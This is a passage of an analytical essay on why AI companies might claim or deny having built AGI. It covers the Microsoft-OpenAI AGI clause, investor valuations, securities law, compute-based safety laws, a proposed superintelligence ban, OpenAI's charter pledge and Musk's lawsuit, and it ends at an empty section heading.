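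Microsoft had some influence over who replaced them. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, Luciano-Adams reports. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he wanted a board that could keep OpenAI from blowing up. The evidence doesn't show that he was thinking about the AGI clause, but directors like these were probably less likely to cut Microsoft off, which would have weakened OpenAI's threat.

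In 2019 Microsoft seemed to give up very little by accepting the clause. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it, since people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, although the Wall Street Journal reports that some did object. By June 2025 Microsoft was reportedly pressing OpenAI to remove the clause, and OpenAI was refusing. The companies responded to reports of the strain with a joint statement that didn't discuss the clause but said that talks were continuing and that they hoped to keep building together for years.

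### The coding agent and the "Five Levels" paper

Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI if an AI coding agent, a system that writes and tests software on its own, became better than an advanced human programmer. OpenAI never made the declaration. But the report is consistent with Microsoft's worry, described in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of one high-performing model.

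A coding agent fits the 2019 definition of AGI poorly, because programming is only one occupation. OpenAI could have argued that software runs much of the economy, so a system that can write any program can also automate most other jobs. But being able to build a tool for a job is different from being able to do the job, and a court might well have rejected the argument. It would still have worked as a bargaining threat if it was good enough to make a long and expensive dispute likely.

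An unpublished OpenAI paper could have undermined the threat. In June 2025, Wired reported on a September 2024 draft of *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which sorted AI systems into five stages instead of drawing a single line at AGI. The draft placed most of OpenAI's models at the first level, roughly that of a beginner across a wide range of tasks. Some were approaching the second level, which included work that might take a trained expert an hour.

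If OpenAI had published this scale, Microsoft could have used it as evidence. Suppose OpenAI had then declared AGI in 2025 because of its coding agent. Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the paper to show that a few months earlier OpenAI's own researchers had put its best models near the bottom of a five-step scale, and asked which level the agent had reached. If OpenAI said the second or third, it would have to explain why AGI begins there, and if it said the fifth, it would have to show that the agent could do everything the paper describes at that level. OpenAI could have avoided the question if the charter's definition were the only one available.

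Published capability levels might have helped OpenAI in the long run, because Microsoft would have struggled to dispute an AGI declaration for a model that clearly met the top level. But OpenAI was negotiating in 2025, when its models were far below that level.

Some of Wired's sources said the Microsoft agreement was one reason the paper hadn't come out. OpenAI denied holding it back to protect the partnership, and called the levels an early attempt at classification, not a scientific paper. Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since companies often abandon drafts, but a precise public scale would still have been inconvenient for OpenAI during the negotiations.

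### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every possible situation. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), studied a buyer and a seller who can both see how their deal has turned out but can't prove it to a court. Their contract can depend only on what a court can check, such as whether the goods changed hands and what the buyer paid. They renegotiate the rest when they know more. Because each side expects to give the other some of the return on its own investment when they renegotiate, both invest too little in the relationship.

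AGI is an even harder case than the one Hart and Moore studied, in which the buyer and seller agree about the facts. OpenAI and Microsoft could have examined the same model and sincerely disagreed about whether it was AGI.

The danger for a company that invests first is called hold-up. Suppose Microsoft can spend $6 billion rebuilding its office software around OpenAI's models and expects to earn $10 billion from it. Once Microsoft has spent the money, OpenAI threatens to declare AGI, which would cut off the next models and make the rebuilt software worthless. Microsoft would rather give up half of the $10 billion than all of it, so it keeps only $5 billion and loses $1 billion overall. If Microsoft foresees this, it won't invest, and the companies will miss out on a $4 billion profit they could have shared.

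The clause didn't stop Microsoft from investing another $10 billion in 2023. But in the same agreement the companies reportedly added the profit test, which would have made an early cut-off harder. The theory predicts that an investor would want such protection before putting more money at risk.

Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI, because it could withhold its approval of the 2025 conversion. GeekWire attributes this veto to Microsoft's contribution of 85% of the money in OpenAI's for-profit partnership. Because SoftBank's money depended on the conversion, delay put more pressure on OpenAI than on Microsoft.

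The companies also had to settle how much of the new corporation Microsoft would own. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation suited Microsoft because its old claim on OpenAI was a sum of money. The target return of $92 billion was 52% of a company worth $177 billion but only 26% of one worth $353 billion. Neither percentage was a realistic forecast of Microsoft's stake, because other investors also had claims, and a witness for Musk put the total owed to all of them at $275 billion. The companies agreed on 32.5%, which dilution reduced to 27%.

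Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst whom Nolan quotes, thought Microsoft had done well in the October 2025 deal. He believed it had given up exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, which it was struggling to do anyway, in exchange for certainty and long-term access to the technology. But the certainty was incomplete, because the revenue share still depended on how a panel interpreted a vague term.

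### Why a date suited both companies

The October arrangement lasted six months. According to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, the companies reopened it because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. The dispute doesn't seem to have started over AGI, but rewriting the payments and the exclusivity gave the companies an obvious opportunity to remove the AGI condition, which affected both.

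OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters (2026) relays The Information's view that the payment cap could help OpenAI make a stronger long-term case to investors. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have had to tell investors that a fifth of its sales went to Microsoft, perhaps indefinitely, unless a panel decided that AGI had arrived. Investors would have struggled to price that uncertainty. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it also had an interest in the share price.

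It also mattered when the companies expected AGI to arrive. A vague trigger is harmless while both sides think they will never reach it, as Microsoft seems to have thought in 2019. A Reuters column reports that by early 2026 Altman was calling AGI a "near-term thing" and had told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that stop when it arrives. If he meant it, he expected the argument with Microsoft to come soon. No panel has to decide whether the end of 2030 has arrived, and neither company can bring that date forward.

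OpenAI gained a lot from the exchange. If The Information's estimates are right, the $38 billion cap saves it $97 billion of the $135 billion it might otherwise have paid through 2030. That is 72% of what it could have saved by having AGI verified on the first day, and OpenAI didn't have to prove it had achieved AGI to get it.

The payments alone don't easily explain why Microsoft took the deal. It accepted at most $38 billion in place of as much as $135 billion. If the only alternatives were receiving all of the $135 billion or losing it immediately to a declaration, the trade made sense only if Microsoft put the chance of losing it at about 72% or more. It's hard to believe that Nadella thought OpenAI was that likely to persuade an independent panel. But the $135 billion was an upper estimate, and Microsoft got other things from the deal. It stopped paying OpenAI a fifth of its own sales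 of OpenAI's models, and it avoided a legal fight over Amazon with OpenAI, which was buying billions of dollars of computing from Microsoft every quarter. OpenAI's threat to declare AGI probably won it some of the $97 billion difference, but the other benefits must account for much of the rest.

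## Do investors reward a company for claiming AGI?

Since April 2026 OpenAI has no longer been able to save on revenue share by declaring AGI, but it still needs investors. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. GeekWire puts its valuation before the new money at $730 billion. OpenAI was losing money, so investors were paying for what they thought the company might become.

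### Why "nearly there" can be worth more than "there"

Suppose investors think an unprofitable AI company has a 20% chance of having AGI and being worth $5 trillion in five years, and an 80% chance of being an ordinary software business worth $200 billion. Its expected value in five years is then $1.16 trillion, and investors who want a 10% annual return would pay about $720 billion for it today. If they ruled out AGI, they would pay about $124 billion.

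On these numbers, each extra percentage point in the chance of AGI adds about $30 billion to the company's value. If investors expected the same outcomes in three years instead of five, they would value the company at about $870 billion. A chief executive therefore has a good financial reason to make AGI seem slightly more likely or slightly closer, and can do so without claiming that the company has already built it.

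Claiming that AGI has arrived should raise the 20% to 100%, but the $5 trillion was also a guess, and investors can now start checking it against the company's accounts. At 25 times annual profit, a $5 trillion company needs to earn $200 billion a year. If this one is still losing money a year after its announcement, investors may decide that it doesn't have AGI after all, or that AGI is less lucrative than they had hoped, perhaps because several rivals also have it and keep cutting their prices. If they now feel sure that the company will be worth $1 trillion in five years, they would pay about $620 billion for it today, which is $100 billion less than when AGI was a one-in-five chance.

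Late in 2025, Altman remarked that OpenAI had built AGI but the world hadn't changed much. An investor who had valued OpenAI on the theory that AGI would transform the economy had reason to worry and to make this kind of reassessment.

A company can answer that profits take time because businesses are slow to reorganise around a new technology. That may well be true, but the claim then amounts to a promise of future profits, which the company could have made without saying that AGI had arrived.

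High valuations don't prove that investors are paying for AGI, though. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of the loss was an accounting effect of a rise in the value of notes and other claims that convert into Anthropic shares. A private funding round valued the company at $965 billion, about 30 times its annualized first-half revenue.

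Anthropic's growth could explain that multiple without a bet on AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than it made in the entire first half. At that rate the multiple falls to about 14, which investors might pay for any software business growing by 45% a quarter. PitchBook (2026), a data company that covers private firms, also considered more ordinary matters when it scored Anthropic ahead of its prospectus, such as who would control the company and whether it had a credible plan to use several vendors after 2029.

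### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may be the only known case of an investor agreeing to pay when AGI arrived. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in February 2026, $35 billion was conditional. The Information, citing three people involved, reported that the condition could be either AGI or an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Amazon named neither, but expected to pay "in the coming months".

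Amazon also had to file the main terms with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales. The public copy blacks out the definition of the "Mandatory Funding Event" that, like an IPO, would have forced Amazon to buy the remaining shares. GeekWire found that Amazon would have had five business days to pay after such an event. It also found that the commitment would expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies ended a separate collaboration agreement.

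In its next quarterly report, Amazon referred to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" but didn't say what they were. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the report and adds that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had to achieve AGI.

Altman seemed to deny this on the day of the announcement, when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took the remark as a sign that the hidden milestone wasn't AGI. Read literally, though, it excluded only deals that stop at AGI, as OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have done under the October 2025 terms. Altman could have agreed that same morning to a payment that starts at AGI without contradicting himself. Although he didn't say so, he may have meant that OpenAI no longer tied any deal to AGI.

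The evidence favours some kind of technical milestone. Both news organisations had sources who pointed to AGI. According to the machine-written summary in 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a later Financial Times report refers to a major breakthrough in AI technology. No public document confirms that the contract used the term AGI or shows how it defined the term.

Even if the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have gained much less than $35 billion by reaching it, because Amazon would have received shares in return. The contract also seems to have fixed the share price in advance. GeekWire found that the exact commitment was $34,999,999,447.98, because the share price didn't divide evenly into $35 billion.

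Suppose OpenAI had announced AGI and investors were so impressed that the shares Amazon was to buy for $35 billion rose to $50 billion. Amazon would have bought them willingly. If investors had been unimpressed and the shares were worth only $25 billion, the AGI trigger would have required Amazon to pay $10 billion more than they were worth. The trigger would therefore have helped OpenAI most if the milestone was met under the contract but investors were unimpressed, so it worked more like insurance against a disappointing market reaction than a prize for AGI.

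### Why Amazon paid

Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had paid all of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. According to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarises Amazon's quarterly report, Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the remaining $35 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion after the quarter ended. Outsiders have to infer what prompted each payment.

OpenAI's IPO filing could not have forced Amazon to pay, although the timing might suggest that it did. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially. Under the terms GeekWire describes, Amazon had until four weeks after OpenAI notified it of the filing or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, whichever came later. OpenAI hadn't published one, so the deadline hadn't arrived.

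A secret AGI milestone fits the payments poorly too. It would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon bought them in at least two portions, before and after 30 June. Amazon may have bought the first portion voluntarily before a milestone forced it to buy the rest. The simpler explanation, which 金融界 relays from the Financial Times, is that OpenAI had met neither condition and Amazon chose to pay early once the April renegotiation with Microsoft was complete.

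So Amazon probably released $35 billion because it had gained the right to sell OpenAI's products, not because of a claim about AGI. This is some evidence that investors care more about access to products than about AGI, but Amazon isn't a typical investor. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. A pension fund that bought OpenAI shares would get no such business.

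The early payment also removed whatever incentive the milestone had given OpenAI to announce AGI.

### "Personally, I think we're there"

US securities law limits what companies can tell investors, whether or not their shares are listed. Suppose an executive at an AI company preparing for an IPO tells a reporter, "Personally, I think we're there."

Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, if the speaker knew the truth or recklessly ignored it. To sue over "we're there", an investor would have to prove that the company had not reached AGI. That requires a definition of AGI, which the executive avoided giving. The investor would also have to show that the executive knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

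A claim is legally riskier for a company in its IPO documents than in an interview. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over an important false statement in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

The word "personally" also matters, because the law treats opinions differently from facts. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's share offering. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a television maker that says its sets have the highest resolution on the market. That statement is false if a rival's sets are sharper. But if the maker says only that it believes this, and sincerely does, it hasn't made a false statement of fact merely because it is mistaken.

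An opinion can still get an executive into legal trouble. It is false if the executive doesn't hold it. It can also contain a false fact, as in "I think we're there, because our model now does most of our engineers' work", when the model doesn't do most of that work. And it can mislead by omission. If the company's researchers had reported the previous week that the model failed most of their tests for AGI, investors might reasonably complain that the executive left this out. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for a document like OpenAI's unpublished *Five Levels* draft. But the Court also said that a speaker doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against the opinion, so a single sceptical memo probably wouldn't be enough.

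Courts also reject lawsuits over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" is a good candidate. "We're there" might be too, although it would be more definite as an answer to a reporter who asked whether the company's model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Puffery is an embarrassing defence for an AI company because its lawyers would have to argue that reasonable investors ignore what its executives say about AGI, even though those executives were asking investors to value the company on its prospects of building AGI.

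Forecasts get special protection, but not in an IPO. A 1995 law created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts if they label the forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Amazon's announcement of the OpenAI deal ends with a long notice of this kind, in which Amazon identifies even words such as "will" and "plans" as signs of a forward-looking statement. Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour, and it doesn't cover companies that have yet to start filing public reports. OpenAI therefore couldn't have relied on it for its own part of the same announcement. (Courts may still excuse a forecast in an IPO if the company surrounded it with specific enough warnings.)

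The safe harbour wouldn't protect a claim that AGI has arrived, because that is a claim about the present. A listed company that says "we expect to reach AGI in 2028" has much better protection than one that says it has already got there. The law and the stock market therefore both give listed companies a reason to say that AGI is close.

A company preparing for an IPO also has to be careful about publicity. Until it publicly files its registration statement, it generally can't offer shares to the public, and the SEC may count an interview as an offer if it raises interest in the shares. The company can announce that it is planning an IPO, but only with a few basic facts. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing, it cited the SEC rule that allows such notices and said that it hadn't set the number of shares or their price and wasn't offering to sell anything. OpenAI's announcement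 was more casual, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

Executives who talk too freely before an IPO can delay the offering or force the company to correct them in its prospectus. In 2011, soon after Groupon filed for its IPO, its chairman told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon later had to tell investors to disregard the remark. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's IPO. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus, which made the company answerable for its contents under the stricter standard that applies to prospectuses. Saying "we're there" to customers at a routine product launch is less risky for an executive than saying it in a magazine profile about the company's future value.

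The SEC has punished companies for overstating what their AI could do, but those cases concerned claims that it could check. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. A few months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were allegedly completing them by hand.

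An AI executive who said that a model had taken over 80% of the company's programming, when the real figure was 20%, would be in similar danger. But "Personally, I think we're there" contains no figure that the SEC could check. The law can punish lies about specific facts but does little to restrain vague claims about AGI, so executives have a reason to keep their claims vague and to make them outside the prospectus.

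### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, exposing itself to section 11 liability for what it said there about its technology. In the prospectus, Anthropic puts less emphasis on AGI than on recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. In Mowshowitz's close reading, this is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. None of his ten main takeaways mentions AGI. The prospectus may still mention it somewhere in its several hundred pages, but AGI evidently isn't the milestone by which Anthropic is asking investors to judge the company.

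The newer term has the same financial advantage as "nearly AGI", because it refers to something valuable that hasn't happened yet. On a timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "closing the loop" comes after today's autonomous agents and is dated "20XX?". In the video for its roadshow, the presentations to prospective investors before an IPO, Anthropic said it keeps finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. It expected this to speed up "as we approach recursive self-improvement", according to a transcript by Willison (2026). The word "approach" lets investors imagine large future gains without committing Anthropic to a date.

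Claims of recursive self-improvement are also easier to support with numbers than claims of AGI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the term's sudden popularity, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool. If the figure were wrong, the company could be in the same position as Presto. But even a correct figure wouldn't settle how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement, since a model can write most of a company's code while people still decide what to build, so the term leaves Anthropic nearly as much room for interpretation as AGI would.

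*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its development could speed up significantly before it realises this has happened. If Anthropic can't tell when its own progress is accelerating, it would struggle to give a court or a business partner the date it reached AGI.

Much of the press coverage concerned Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls the filing unusually candid and reports that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

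A warning that a product could threaten humanity implies that the product is extremely powerful, which might appeal to some investors. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that such warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the cautious company, but that they mean more in a prospectus, where Anthropic can be liable for what it says. This is partly right, but liability mostly discourages companies from leaving risks out, since investors rarely have reason to sue over a risk that was exaggerated. Any competent lawyer would have advised Anthropic to include extinction if its managers thought the chance was even slight. The warnings are therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic take the danger seriously enough to disclose it, but weak evidence that they think AGI is close.

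Nobody can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because its prospectus wasn't public by early December 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that OpenAI's IPO was now expected in 2027. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, it will also have to file its most important contracts, which ought to include its current agreement with Microsoft. Investors might then learn whether Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods still depends on AGI, unless OpenAI redacts the definition as well.

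## Which laws and pledges make it costly to admit AGI?

Securities law makes it risky to claim AGI falsely. Other laws, and OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, could discourage a company from admitting that it has built AGI, because the admission might bring new safety duties, delay a product or even send someone to prison. Current laws give companies little reason to keep quiet, because they attach no duties to the word "AGI" and instead base them on computing power, revenue and particular dangers.

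### Laws based on computing power

Three laws set the main safety duties for developers of the largest models. The European and Californian laws are in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that made it similar to California's.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
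| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

(The figure 10^25 means ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations.)

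California's duties for AI developers depend on computing power and revenue, so announcing AGI doesn't trigger them. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $600 million in revenue last year has all of these duties even if the model performs poorly, while a start-up that reached AGI with a hundredth of that computing power would have none.

The European law is more flexible. The European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, and it may consider the model's test results, its autonomy and how many people use it. If the start-up advertised its model as AGI, the Commission would have an obvious reason to examine it. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it would struggle to do so while telling customers that the model is AGI. In both cases the claim would be evidence,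 but the Commission would still have to assess the model.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His claim triggered no legal check. The US government's review before the release was voluntary and didn't amount to approval, and the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, so it was almost certainly above every threshold in the table, and OpenAI would have had the same duties without Brockman's claim.

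Admitting a more specific capability than AGI can create a duty in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for models at a certain level of danger, the developer must provide them once it rates a model at that level.

Legal incentives to rate a model's abilities low seem to have mattered in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had given the model its second-highest rating for cybersecurity danger. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests hadn't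 shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but its legal defence depended on rating the model's autonomy low.

Whether it pays to deny a capability depends partly on the penalty. Suppose that admitting a dangerous capability would delay a release by two months and cost a company $1 billion in profit. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, so on fines alone the company would do better to deny the capability even if it was certain to be caught. Under the EU's law, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, so denial would pay only if the chance of that fine was below two-thirds.

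Denying that AGI has arrived carries other risks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers, so an executive who lied about a model would have to rely on everyone who had seen the test results to keep quiet.

### A bill that would punish the admission

A law that banned AGI outright would give companies a much stronger reason to deny having it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that comes close to this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Congress hasn't passed it. The bill would forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), one definition covers AI that outperforms people in "most domains or tasks" that involve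 thinking, and the other covers AI that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

The first definition closely resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. An OpenAI executive who formally stated that a model met the charter's definition would nearly be admitting that the company had built superintelligence. The company's lawyers could still argue that "most economically valuable work" isn't the same as "most domains". A model might do nearly all programming, law and accounting, which pay well, and still be worse than people in most fields.

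An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have left less room for that argument. It covered systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI on almost any definition. The summary's penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

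The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Sanders and Casar have said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the ban would cover models that companies already have.

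This conflicts with what AI companies tell investors. Anthropic's prospectus emphasises recursive self-improvement, and the company has reported that Claude writes most of its code. Under the bill, a prosecutor could quote the same statements as evidence of a crime. Anthropic would have a strong reason to describe Claude as a tool that saves typing and to say that people still make all the important research decisions.

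The bill would ban the system rather than the claim, so denial would help a company only if the authorities couldn't find out for themselves. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department to monitor leading models throughout their development. But a company could avoid running the tests that would reveal a banned trait. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that deliberately avoided testing might count as reckless, but a prosecutor would probably find it easier to convict one whose own researchers had measured and recorded the trait.

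A pending bill can still affect what companies write today, since old emails and prospectuses could later be evidence of what they knew. The effect is probably small while the bill's chances look poor. A narrower bill might do better. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone and thinks it could win some Republican support.

Two other Senate bills would create much less incentive to deny AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises, would make federal testing of advanced AI mandatory, so a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny simply by playing down its model. The other, a 2025 bill described by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, does define AGI, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. But it would only set up a Pentagon committee to study AGI, so a company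 would lose nothing by meeting the definition.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI before it does, and to help that project instead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described this clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

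The charter's promise makes it expensive for OpenAI to admit that a rival is close to AGI, which gives the company a reason to avoid such forecasts. If Altman said publicly that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, that would meet the charter's suggested trigger of a better-than-even chance. Unless OpenAI could show that Anthropic wasn't safety-conscious or that OpenAI was ahead, it would then have to stop competing with Anthropic and give up much of the business that investors had valued at $852 billion.

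If OpenAI has already built AGI, nobody else can come close to building it "before we do", so the promise in its charter no longer applies. Taken literally, Brockman's remark in September would have released OpenAI from that promise. He probably wasn't thinking about the charter, but the clause gives OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early and no reason to deny having it.

The charter is less clear about what happens when two companies are close, because "before we do" could refer to coming close first or to finishing first. If Anthropic's chance of success within two years passed 50% in March and OpenAI's did so in June, Anthropic would have come close first. But if OpenAI's chance was 70% by June and Anthropic's only 60%, OpenAI could reply that it was now likely to finish first.

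No rival could easily enforce the promise. OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a company without such an agreement would have little basis for a lawsuit. An agreement between two leading AI companies that one would stop competing might also break antitrust law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a better claim, because they made the charter part of the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, interprets the agreements as requiring the new corporation to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. But the campaign's list of commitments mentions only a duty to publish the charter, which OpenAI meets by leaving it on its website.

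OpenAI also seems less attached to the promise than it was. Euronews (2026) reported in April that a new statement of the company's principles played down AGI and left the promise out. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. That is quite different from promising to help whoever builds AGI first. The charter still contains the promise, though, and OpenAI has said little publicly about how it now regards that commitment.

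### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit is a Delaware charity headquartered in California. They let the restructuring proceed in return for 20 concessions. In Not For Private Gain's list of the concessions, none takes effect when AGI arrives. The most important ones already apply to every model. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and caused others by requesting more information.

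Admitting that AGI exists would still increase the pressure on OpenAI, whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. While AGI is some years away, the company can argue that almost anything it does, including selling chatbots to raise money, helps to prepare for it. Once the company says that AGI exists, the attorneys general can ask who is benefiting. They are entitled to regular meetings with its leaders and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI also has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and it would look odd if that report ignored the arrival of AGI.

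Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, say that the California attorney general's office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to their public records request. They belong to a coalition that campaigns for tighter oversight of the company, and they don't say what the investigation covers. A rival or customer that thought OpenAI had broken its commitments could complain to the two attorneys general but couldn't enforce the agreements itself.

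The duty to consider only the mission might also have restricted OpenAI's power to declare AGI under the Microsoft contract. A verified declaration would have saved OpenAI billions of dollars in revenue share. The directors were supposed to disregard those savings if they treated the declaration as a safety and security matter, but could consider them if they treated it as a commercial decision. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security", and Aguilar and Bracy point out that its articles of incorporation don't define the term.

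### Musk's request for a finding of AGI

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had founded a competing developer, xAI, the year before, asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model, and Musk asked for a similar ruling on models that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI insisted that it hadn't achieved AGI.

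Musk cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the top tenth on the US bar exam, and a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers said the model could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Musk argued that AGI would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, because the board formed after Altman's brief dismissal was too close to Microsoft ever to declare it.

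OpenAI denied the claim. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told employees in a memo that GPT-4 wasn't AGI. He wrote that it could do small tasks in many jobs, but people still did vastly more of the economy's work. Kwon had the better argument under the charter's definition, because a model can pass the bar exam without being able to run a case for six months. The researchers Musk quoted had also called GPT-4 incomplete.

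Financial interests help explain why OpenAI was denying that it had reached AGI while its competitor was asserting that it had. A ruling for Musk could have taken GPT-4 away from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, while xAI would have gained from the disruption. The ruling would also have been worth far less to OpenAI than its own declaration. OpenAI could bargain with Microsoft by threatening to declare AGI as long as it controlled the timing, but it couldn't have offered to withhold a ruling that a court had already made.

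Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He filed a new case in federal court that August, and the claims that reached trial in 2026 were about OpenAI's charitable mission. He lost in May, when the jury found he had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding. By then a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have achieved little, because Microsoft's licence had covered post-AGI models since October 2025.

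### The "Critical" rating

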